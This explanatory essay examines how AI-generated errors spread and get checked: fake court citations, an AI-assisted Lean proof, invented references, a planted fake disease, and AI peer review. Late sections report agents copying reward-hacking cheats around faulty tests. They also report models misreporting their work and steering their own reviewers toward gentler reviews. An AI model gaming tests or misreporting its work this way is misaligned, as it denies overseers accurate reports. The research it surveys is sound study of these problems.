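In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case over a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the passenger's lawyers filed a document on March 1, 2023 citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of them. When the judge demanded copies, the passenger's lawyers supplied text that ChatGPT had also made up. One of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and had accepted its answer of yes.

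Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 that June. He wrote that fake opinions waste the opposing side's time and money, take up the court's time and may deprive the client of arguments based on real precedents. The check took minutes, but the letters, orders and hearing that followed took more than three months.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions finding that someone had relied on material invented by AI. He told reporters in 2025 that he had gone from recording about two cases a week to two or three a day. By early November that year the database held 509 cases, according to *The New York Times*, and it has grown since. Many of the people responsible had no lawyer and may not have known how to look up a case.

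Those numbers don't measure how common fake citations are. The database omits fake citations that nobody noticed, or that a judge noticed but didn't mention in a decision. It may also have grown partly because judges and opposing lawyers had learned to look for them. Several hundred cases are very few compared with the tens of millions that American state courts alone receive each year.

Errors that take slightly more work to check are already caught less often. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided in September 2025, a California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. Many of the cited cases existed but didn't contain the quoted words. The court fined the lawyer $10,000 but refused to make him pay the other side's legal costs, partly because the other side's lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications either.

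A reader can catch a false quotation in minutes by opening the case and searching it. Deciding whether a genuine quotation supports the argument takes legal judgement, and opposing lawyers often disagree. Charlotin's database mainly covers errors that are beyond dispute.

Many lawyers who filed fake citations simply believed the AI tool. Few can have weighed the time saved against the fine, since a public ruling may damage a career far more than the fine does. But skipping the check still saved them time, while opponents and judges did most of the work of finding the fakes. If a brief has 20 citations that take three minutes each to check, skipping the check saves an hour. If that hour is worth $400 and the fine is $5,000, skipping the check saves money on average as long as the chance of being fined is below 8%.

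### Mathematics: a proof that nobody had read

In November 2026, a much harder checking problem took a day to solve. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, after about six weeks of work with Claude. He released the proof in Lean as 17,374,215 lines of code in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Reading it at one line a second, without stopping, would take 201 days.

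The next day, the groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks each step of a proof and accepts it only if it follows from basic axioms and earlier steps.

Lean has had bugs, however, so the checkers used several kernels written in different programming languages, which are unlikely to share a mistake. Two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checkers also worked from an exported copy, in case the original files contained malicious code. One independent kernel checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in about three.

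noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three things that a kernel's approval doesn't guarantee:

- The author may have added an axiom, and so assumed something that needed proof.
- The author may have left a gap, which Lean lets people mark with the word "sorry" and come back to later.
- The formal statement may not say what people think it says.

Lean can list everything that a theorem assumes, which exposes added axioms and gaps. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found only the three standard axioms in Alpöge's proof. The list doesn't show whether the formal statement matches the conjecture, so a person has to compare them.

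The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that certain points where a function called zeta equals zero all lie on one line. Suppose someone mistakenly wrote the formal statement so that it covered only a region where zeta is never zero. The statement would be true and easy to prove, and the kernel would rightly accept a proof of it, but the proof would have no bearing on the hypothesis.

Mathlib's contributors had written a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, only a few lines long, before this proof existed. The checkers confirmed that Alpöge's proof ended in exactly that statement. Sutherland also used the proof to derive claims known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. These derivations would probably have failed if the statement had been wrong. People therefore had to scrutinise only the statement and the definitions behind it, and could leave the other millions of lines to the kernels.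 Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof exceedingly likely to be correct but said that no human yet understood it, and Alpöge admitted that he didn't understand parts of it. In a post quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge explained that he hadn't published an ordinary paper because he didn't want a "slop writeup" attached to the problem. He also conceded that the Lean code, although it compiled, was "full of garbage". Five days after the announcement, a version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than half a per cent of the original length, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that one too.

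Mathematicians use the ideas in one proof to find others, which they can't do if nobody can follow the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for resolving the Riemann hypothesis, requires a qualifying publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute hadn't decided whether to award the prize.

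### Proofs in ordinary prose

AI systems also write proofs in the mixture of words and symbols that mathematicians normally use, which no kernel can check directly. The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI, warns that models produce unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. In a recent round of the First Proof project, described by Nee and colleagues, four AI systems tried ten unpublished research problems. Experts passed at least one submitted solution for seven of them. That is an impressive result, but experts had to read the solutions to identify those seven problems.

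Experts can also miss errors. The journal Physics Letters B published a paper by the physicist Steve Hsu built on an idea from GPT-5. Peter Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop* recounts that another physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim, then examined the paper and concluded that it was wrong. A commenter on Woit's post summarized the complaint by saying that the paper claimed to show one thing but used a test for something else. Another commenter thought "nonsense" was too harsh a word for it.

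Lean might not have caught this mistake, because every line of the calculation could have been right if the fault lay in the choice of test. A person would still have had to judge that choice, just as people had to compare Alpöge's formal statement with the Riemann hypothesis. Physics often lacks the kind of agreed library statement that was available for the Riemann hypothesis.

Mathematicians could ask authors to translate more proofs into Lean. The 47,127 listings on arXiv didn't have to include formal proofs, and translating proofs has taken a lot of work. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, describes the de Bruijn factor, which is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. Its author suspects the factor is very large in that field, which would explain why so few of the field's theorems are in Lean. AI systems that write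 Lean code can reduce the work. Until authors routinely use them, a mathematics paper can be checkable in principle and still wait months for a referee.

### Does cheap checking explain the difference?

The table sets the four settings side by side, using the best-documented example from each.

| Example | What a check takes | Who did the extra work | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulaic health papers | Comparing many studies, and perhaps years of new research | Referees, and researchers who audited the papers later | Weak findings entered journals |
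| curl's security reports | Often hours, plus a repair if the flaw is real | A few maintainers | The bounty ended, reports stopped for a month and minor flaws became public |
| Citations in court | Minutes | Opposing lawyers and judges | Courts fined lawyers |
| The Riemann proof | Minutes of computing, plus a short statement for people to read | Volunteers, for about a day | Mathematicians accepted a proof before they understood it |

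Easy checks don't prevent slop. Courts have received filings that cite invented cases, even though confirming that a case exists is one of the easiest checks. When the check happens seems to matter more. A Lean proof with a faulty step fails before anyone has to read it, and so does a change to curl's code that breaks a test. A court accepts a filing first and leaves someone else to find the errors.

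Errors seem to last longer when they are harder to check. Avianca's lawyers exposed the fake cases in two weeks, and afterwards nobody could sensibly argue that the cases existed. Some of the formulaic health papers had been in journals for years before Suchak and colleagues tested them, and the tests showed only that 15 findings had weak support, so those findings could still be correct.

Better AI may not solve the problem by itself. The reports sent to curl improved greatly within a few months, yet its maintainers ended up with more work. Something similar might happen in health research if AI began to produce thousands of plausible and mostly sound findings, because someone would still have to decide which ones should change how doctors treat patients.

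But the four settings differ in much more than how hard it is to check a claim. The curl project offered up to $10,000 for a critical flaw, while researchers who wrote formulaic papers may have needed publications for promotion. Lawyers risked fines. Alpöge had his own reputation and his employer's at stake, and he had chosen one of the most famous problems in mathematics, so experts set aside other work to examine his proof. They wouldn't do that for an obscure result, even if it were easy to check.

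Even at curl, it is hard to separate the effect of payment from the effect of having no automatic test. The same people handled code changes and security reports over the same period, and slop became a problem only in the reports. These had no automatic test, but they were also the only submissions for which curl paid a bounty. Slop vanished soon after the payments ended, which suggests that money was the cause, but AI tools were improving at the same time. Maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same shift to better reports, and the end of a bounty can't explain the shift in all of those projects.

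Errors are also easier to count in some settings than in others, since fake citations are much easier to detect than wrong conclusions. A journal could run a fairer test by requiring data and working code from a random half of its authors, then paying experts to audit equal numbers of papers from each half.

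## How unchecked errors return as evidence

Avianca's lawyers exposed the invented court cases within two weeks, but many errors circulate for years. Other people may repeat them, and readers can easily mistake the repetitions for independent support.

Suppose a county health officer's report states that weekly text messages to teenagers cut pregnancies by 30%, and cites a study that doesn't exist. The officer posts the report on the county's website without looking up the study. Within a few years, the claim could look well established even though nobody has ever tested it.

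### Citations copied from other citations

A researcher finds the county's report and copies the claim and its reference into an article in a peer-reviewed journal. Readers will probably assume that the researcher read the study and that a referee would have noticed if it didn't exist.

Researchers copied references long before AI. *Read before you cite!* uses misprints to estimate how often. If 100 papers misprint a reference but contain only 20 different misprints, about 80 of the misprints must have been copied. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* recounts an older case in which a renowned book got a paper's title wrong, and 34 of 148 later papers that cited both works repeated the error. Someone who copies a reference may still have read the paper, but a reference to a nonexistent paper is just as easy to copy.

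AI has made such references more common. Zhao, Wang and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026). Some real works can't be found either, because databases omit them or software misreads their titles, so they measured how far the share of missing titles had risen above its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint server used mainly by social scientists and lawyers. If the trend held for the rest of the year, the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

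A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University found far fewer fake citations, identifying 4,046 in 2,810 biomedical papers published since January 2023, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, as reported in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

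Zhao and colleagues' rate implies about 14 invented references per 100 biomedical papers, compared with about 0.6 in Topaz's latest figures. The gap may be partly because Topaz's team verified only references with a standard identifier, as *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes, and invented works may often lack one. Zhao and colleagues' method could also count some real but obscure works as invented. The true number is uncertain, but both teams found a sharp rise from mid-2024. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which checked references by hand, also found an increase at a computing education conference, from 3 confirmed invented references in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in the 2026 proceedings, though both counts are very small.

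Most of these references survive review. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 biology preprints through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers that Topaz's team identified. Topaz says that other papers already cite some of the fakes and that some appear in reviews used in medical care, but doesn't say how many.

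Looking up a reference can even make it seem more real. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, creates entries for some works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries for works that don't seem to exist. Someone checking the county's missing study might find such an entry and stop checking.

These counts, like the scandals over fake citations, are weak evidence of how many conclusions are wrong, because authors can attach an invented reference to a true statement.

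### An invented disease in chatbot answers

An official in a neighbouring county asks an AI search assistant whether text messages work. It finds the first county's report, the journal article and a news story about the article, and answers that several sources report a 30% reduction. But all three rely on the same nonexistent study, so their agreement provides no additional evidence that text messages work.

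Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested whether chatbots would repeat a planted falsehood. In early 2024 her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens, and described it in two blog posts and two preprints. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one of the papers stated that it was made up. Yet by April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as intriguing and relatively rare, and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light.

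Chatbots gave some of those answers when asked about bixonimania by name. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, she said in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. They suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned screens.

That November the disease appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 people with dark circles around their eyes and found that those with worse circles spent more time looking at screens. Immediately after discussing this finding, they call bixonimania an emerging form of the condition, linked to blue light, and cite a source for it. Readers therefore saw a correlation from real patients beside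 a disease that seemed to explain it, although the study had not tested anyone for bixonimania.

The journal later retracted the article over its authors' objections, as Sharp recounts. Osmanovic Thunström says the article had made chatbots treat the disease as more real. That is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing the chatbots' answers before and after publication.

The experiment was unusually favourable to the falsehood because bixonimania was a new word, so no genuine research could contradict what the team had planted. A false claim about asthma would appear alongside thousands of real papers on the disease. The case shows that an invented finding can spread from a preprint to a chatbot and into a journal, but not how often this happens.

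### Reviews that include withdrawn studies

The text-message claim next reaches a systematic review, in which researchers gather all the studies they can find on a question and often combine the results in a weighted average, called a meta-analysis. Suppose the reviewers can't obtain the missing study and take its figure from the journal article. If seven genuine studies average a 5% reduction and all eight count equally, adding the false 30% raises the average to about 8%. Readers see a modest, believable result from eight studies, and the average hides the 30% figure that might have made them suspicious.

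Retracted clinical trials can distort the evidence used in medical guidelines. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,330 trials retracted for any reason, whether or not AI was involved, and found 847 systematic reviews that had used them. It recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials. The average effect changed direction in 8.4% of them, for example from benefit to harm, and 16.0% gained or lost statistical significance. Meta-analyses of a few studies changed most. Sixty-eight reviews with badly distorted conclusions had fed into 157 guideline documents.

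These percentages apply only to meta-analyses that included a retracted trial. Contamination looks much rarer among reviews in general. Tang and Cai (2025), in *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, examined 200,000 life-science reviews and found that 0.15% had used retracted paper-mill articles as evidence. They could count only articles that journals had already retracted, so the true share is probably higher.

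Retraction doesn't reliably stop an article from being used. About a third of the citations that Tang and Cai found came after the article's retraction. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

AI tools can miss retractions too. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. When asked for an overview of the topic, each tool included between 2 and 8 of the papers without a warning. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five of the researchers' questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools designed for research didn't do this for any paper, possibly because some rely on databases that are slow to record retractions. Newer tools may do better, since checking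 a paper's retraction status is easy to automate.

### What a model learns from the record

An AI developer then collects the county's report, the article and the review as training text. The resulting model may output the 30% figure without a source. The figure looks like common knowledge to readers, who no longer have a reference they could look up and find missing from the library.

A language model may learn a paper's claims without learning that the paper was retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Without web access, the models labelled 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted. They wrongly labelled about one in a thousand sound papers as retracted. Models that can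 search the web can check for a retraction notice, but they may not do so.

Researchers once had a broader worry about training on AI text, called model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each largely on the output of the one before. The models lost rare cases first, and later ones produced nonsense. But developers don't have to throw away human writing when they train a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two approaches, one where AI output replaces the original data and one where it is added to that data. In a simple statistical model, the error grew with every generation when the data was replaced, but stayed below about 1.64 times the first generation's error when AI output was added. Experiments with small language and image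 models showed a similar contrast.

Developers who keep enough human text therefore seem able to avoid collapse. This protects a model's general quality, but it doesn't remove the claim about text messages, because a model can produce well-written, well-informed text and still repeat one false figure.

### From one AI agent to the next

Finally, an AI agent planning next year's health budget asks a second agent for the evidence. The second replies "30% reduction, confirmed by a systematic review", and the first builds a spending plan on it. The official who reads the plan sees detailed costs and savings that all depend on the figure, but not the search that produced it.

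There is little direct evidence on how false claims spread between agents, but Vaid (2026) ran a related experiment on cheating in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. AI agents were given programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The rules prohibited working around the test. Among agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' code, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work and 94% when it contained a cheat marked "accepted".

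Correcting the record helped only partly. Copying fell from 96% to 68% after a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that later saw these cheats still cheated. Similarly, people continue to cite retracted papers after the retraction notice appears.

The comparison is limited because a copied cheat gets the agent's code past the test, while repeating a false statistic usually brings no similar reward. All the tasks were also programming problems, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and one model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied it. The effect also depended on what the agents could see. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Among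 fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Agents that pass on short reports may spread bad habits much less than agents that share all their work, although Vaid didn't test whether they would accept a false statement in the notes.

### When does a false claim die out?

In a simple model, whether an error spreads depends on how often it is repeated and how soon it is corrected. Suppose each document containing the error leads to an average of *r* new documents that repeat it each year, until someone corrects that document *T* years after it appears. Each document then leads to *r* × *T* new ones on average. The error spreads if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

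| New repetitions a year | Years until correction | Copies per copy | Copies in the fifth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 243 |

AI could raise both numbers by helping people write more documents and leaving checkers with longer queues. But it could lower *T* if it made checking faster.

Correction takes longest in hard-to-check domains, where tests are slow and experts may dispute the result. In Xu and colleagues' study, half of the retracted trials stayed in the literature for more than 21 months, and a quarter for about seven and a half years or longer. An error corrected after 21 months dies out if each copy leads to fewer than 0.56 repetitions a year. For an error corrected after seven and a half years, the limit is 0.13 a year. Those times cover only original trials that journals retracted. In the model,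 every copy needs its own correction, but few systematic reviews ever issue one.

The model sets no limit on the number of people who might repeat a claim. *A SIR epidemic model for citation dynamics* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) includes such a limit by treating citations of physics papers like infections in a finite population. The model also leaves out chance. If repetitions occur at random and average 1.5 per copy, about 42% of errors that start with a single document still die out. It also doesn't account for repetitions that criticize the claim, which may shorten an error's life.

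Corrections have to spread as well. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) describes a model in which people can learn of a retraction only after they have come to believe the false claim, and some never learn of it. In this model, a later retraction can work better because more people already know the claim and can pass the news on. The simple model implies instead that earlier correction is always better. Which model is closer to the truth probably depends on how news of a correction travels.

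### Errors that fail in use

People who build on a wrong claim sometimes discover the error. A chemist who follows a faulty recipe gets the wrong product, and a programmer who uses a faulty library sees the program crash. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016) argues that a false claim accepted as fact will start to conflict with other facts, until the field has to re-examine it.

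*Is This Correct?* (Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a mathematical model. Each new claim builds on an earlier one, and some people adding claims check a few steps back along the chain first. Popular claims attract more new claims and so more checks. If the checks are frequent enough and go back far enough, every error eventually dies out, along with everything built on it.

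*Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues, 2023) extends this to claims that rest on several others. It also proves that an error may survive forever if newcomers check less often than they introduce errors, no matter how far back each check goes. If half of newcomers check but recognise an error only one time in five, the effect is the same as if one in ten checked perfectly. Both models assume that once someone finds an error, everybody knows about it, but this is far from true of retracted trials.

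An error can cause a failure only if something depends on it. Banchhor and colleagues could have deleted their sentence about bixonimania without changing any of their results, so nothing in their study could have gone wrong because of it. Many background citations could also be deleted without changing a paper's results.

The text-message claim is more likely to be checked, because counties will spend money on it. If twenty counties send the messages and pregnancies don't fall, somebody may go back and look for the original study. But teenage pregnancy in the United States has been falling for decades, so the counties would probably see a decline whether or not the messages worked, and could take that as evidence that they did.

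## Using AI to check AI output

An AI checker could have stopped the text-message claim the day the county posted its report by searching for the cited study and flagging that it doesn't exist. If AI lowers the cost of checking as fast as it lowers the cost of writing, a field can check ten times as many documents on its present budget, and the volume of documents no longer threatens to overwhelm verification.

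Checking with AI is already cheap. In autumn 2025, AAAI, a large AI conference, gave an AI-written review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 each. At that price, AI reviews of the roughly 30,700 papers sent to NeurIPS in 2026 would cost less than $31,000. The human reviews took an estimated 184,000 hours.

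### What an AI checker does

Suppose the health officer gives an AI checker the ten-page report on preventing teenage pregnancy. The checker lists the report's claims, looks up the reference for each one, reruns any code supplied with it and repeats the calculations. Then it compares the conclusion with the evidence. Some of these steps can be tested without relying on the checker's judgement.

| Step | Independent test | What the test leaves open |
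|---|---|---|
| List the claims | None, unless the authors supply their own list | Whether the checker missed or misread a claim |
| Trace the references | A catalogue shows whether a work exists, and a text search finds a quotation | Whether the work supports the claim |
| Rerun the code | The output matches the published figures or it doesn't | Whether the code does the right analysis |
| Repeat the calculations | A second program gives the same answer or it doesn't | Whether this was the right calculation |
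| Compare the conclusion with the evidence | None | Everything |

Rerunning the code is the simplest way to reproduce a result. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from writing new code using only the paper's description, and from changing reasonable choices in the analysis to see whether the result holds. A rerun would catch a miscopied figure, but it wouldn't reveal that a programme seems to work only because the authors left out one county. A checker could discover that by varying the analysis.

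AAAI's checker read each paper in five passes, which covered the framing of the problem, the clarity of the presentation, the evaluation of the work, its correctness, and its relation to earlier research. It could test the mathematics by running code and search the web for related papers. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

### AI reviews at conferences

Biswas and colleagues asked authors and conference reviewers to rate AI and human reviews, and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria. The largest lead was 0.67 points on a five-point scale, for spotting technical errors. But respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Among the conference's reviewers and chairs, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49% agreed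 that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

Opinions can't show how many errors a checker misses, so Biswas and colleagues also had a language model insert 783 errors, one at a time, into papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the full system with a model given a single instruction to review the paper.

| Where the error was | Caught with a single instruction | Caught by the full system |
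|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluation | 52% | 75% |
| Framing of the problem | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance and relation to earlier work | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | 43% | 64% |

The system was best at catching errors that a calculation or an experiment could reveal and worst at catching those that required judging a paper's place in the field. The specialised pass caught 53% of the errors in the latter category, but the final review omitted some of those it caught.

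AI systems planted the errors and looked for them, and a language model decided whether each review had caught the planted error. Mistakes that people make, or that a whole field shares, may be harder to find. The test also didn't measure how often the system criticised something that was correct. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites false-positive rates as high as 35% for current error-detection tools.

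AI doesn't have to be very good at reviewing to outperform human reviewers, though. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a flaw that the researchers had inserted. GPT-4, now a very old model, could find some of the inserted flaws.

Authors can use the same tools before anyone else sees their work. Google offered AI feedback to people preparing papers for ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, and about 4,500 papers received it. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, surveyed the authors afterwards and got 869 replies. 35.4% of respondents whose papers contained theory said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Authors who found the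 tool useful were probably more likely to reply, but the gaps they reported were probably real, since people rarely spend an hour fixing a proof they believe is correct.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 31,020 arXiv papers, in which AI feedback raised the share of papers that authors revised within a month by 12.55% relative to the control group. The figure doesn't measure whether the revisions made the papers more accurate.

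Kim and colleagues ran a randomised trial during ICML's review process. Some reviewers were allowed to use AI to understand papers and polish their reviews, and others were not allowed to use it. Papers under the two policies had almost identical acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) and average scores (3.31 and 3.32). The trial provides little evidence about AI checking, because neither policy let reviewers ask AI to judge the paper. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted using it in a prohibited way.

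A test at NeurIPS compares reviewers who have no AI help with reviewers who have open-ended or structured AI help. Senior reviewers rate the reviews without knowing which kind of help each reviewer had. But a rating mostly measures whether a review seems good, and a review can seem good without catching the paper's errors. Planting a few known errors in the papers would directly test whether reviewers catch them.

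### When the answer key is wrong

AI has helped find errors in experts' solutions to physics problems with definite answers. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from experts, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. They initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answer was right in each of those cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of under $3 a problem.

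*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing on a larger scale. Physicists examined six widely used sets of physics problems to learn why AI models had lost marks. In the three sets drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 supposed model errors they examined were really faults in the question, the answer key or the marking. One automatic marker gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is equal. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known collection of very hard questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the physicists removed faulty questions and corrected the marking.

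This suggests an efficient way to check expert work, in which an AI system solves the problem independently and people look only where the two answers differ. But they never see the cases where the model and the expert made the same mistake. For four of the six sets, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. A wrong answer in the key would have counted as correct if the model had given it too.

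A right answer can also come from a bad argument. *PHYRD* (2026), a test of whether models can derive and extend published physics results, warns that matching numbers don't prove the analysis behind them is valid. In that test, models with computing tools made far fewer calculation errors than models without them, but about as many conceptual errors.

### Reproducing 2,226 papers

The largest attempt so far to check published research with AI ran for 19 days in July and August 2026. It aimed to reproduce the major claims of every ICML 2026 paper, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for participants' AI agents. Participants chose a paper, had a coding agent test its claims and published a log of the work. An automated judge then gave a verdict on each claim, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), and the organisers offered prizes for the best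 reproductions.

The 1,221 participants covered 2,226 papers, about a third of those the conference had accepted. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, gives the results:

- 51% of the papers had at least one verified claim, and 266 papers were fully reproduced.
- 23% had at least one claim that an agent had falsified or that was contested.
- 242 papers had conflicting results from independent teams.

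Many other attempts were inconclusive, often because the authors hadn't released what the agent needed or because the agent had the resources for only a small-scale test.

The 23% isn't an error rate for machine-learning research. The logs covered 35,908 claims, or about 16 per paper. If an agent tests 16 correct claims and wrongly reports a failure 2% of the time, it has a 28% chance of reporting at least one failure. When people reviewed the agents' falsifications, some turned out to be mistaken. Others were real, including a flawed theorem and a program that didn't use the formula described in its paper. Some authors have confirmed the problems and begun correcting them.

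The conflicting verdicts show what the automated judge could and couldn't do. Replying to a post by ProCreations, who was then second on the leaderboard, another user counted 405 claims that had been both verified and falsified. One was a mathematical statement about a range of values that included its endpoint, 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested the endpoint and found that the statement failed there. Another participant's agent tested four values well inside the range, dismissed a near miss at 0.66 as an effect of slow convergence, and reported that the statement held.

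The judge accepted both reports because each verdict matched the evidence in its own log. Its task didn't include deciding which test was right. A person who knows that mathematical claims often fail at the edge of their range could quickly resolve the conflict, but someone has to notice it first. If the second agent alone had checked this paper, the claim would have counted as verified.

### Writing for the checker

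Authors can also influence an AI checker's judgement by rewording their papers. Baumann and colleagues took 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and gave each one to a language model along with its AI review. The model rewrote the text without new experiments or human oversight, for about 25 cents a paper. AI reviewers then scored the papers 0.45 points higher on average, on a scale of 1 to 10. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more cautious or more emphatic wording. The more substantive ones were mostly new interpretations that the experiments didn't support.

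The gain is modest, but some results are more favourable to AI reviewers. *AiraXiv* (2026), which describes a publishing platform with built-in AI review, reports a correlation of 0.43 between AI scores and people's final decisions at a conference. AI-generated papers also got lower AI scores on average than human-written ones, so the AI reviewers didn't simply prefer AI prose.

Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research describes a harder case, in which the checker reads another model's account of its own work. When he asked for a critical review and told the reviewer not to trust existing write-ups, he got a reasonable picture of fairly simple tasks. On larger ones, four things went wrong:

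- Models that set up their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to much gentler reviews.
- Write-ups sometimes convinced a reviewer that a model had done work it hadn't, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for exactly that kind of cheating.
- Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if he hadn't told them what kind to look for.
- Ratings could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better.

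Models under review also excused skipped parts as "future work" or documented limitations, and the reviewer often accepted these excuses. Newer models have since overtaken the ones he used, but his fourth point would still concern anyone who uses AI ratings to choose between drafts, because the draft with the most hidden flaws may get the best rating.

A reviewer could avoid much of this by ignoring the write-up and inspecting the work itself. That is practical for code, because the reviewer can run it, but less so for a policy analysis, where the written argument is most of the work.

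### Why a second checker may add little

An office might respond by using two checkers. Suppose each one misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But if they tend to miss the same errors, the share that gets past both is

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*),

where *m* is the share each one misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses. With *m* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.6, this comes to 0.04 + 0.096, or 13.6%. The second checker was supposed to catch four-fifths of what the first one missed, but catches only about a third.

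Adding more checkers of the same kind doesn't help much either. The last column below uses a standard statistical model, the beta-binomial, in which some errors are harder than others for every checker to catch.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that two checkers both miss | Errors that ten checkers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.00001% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 0.7% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

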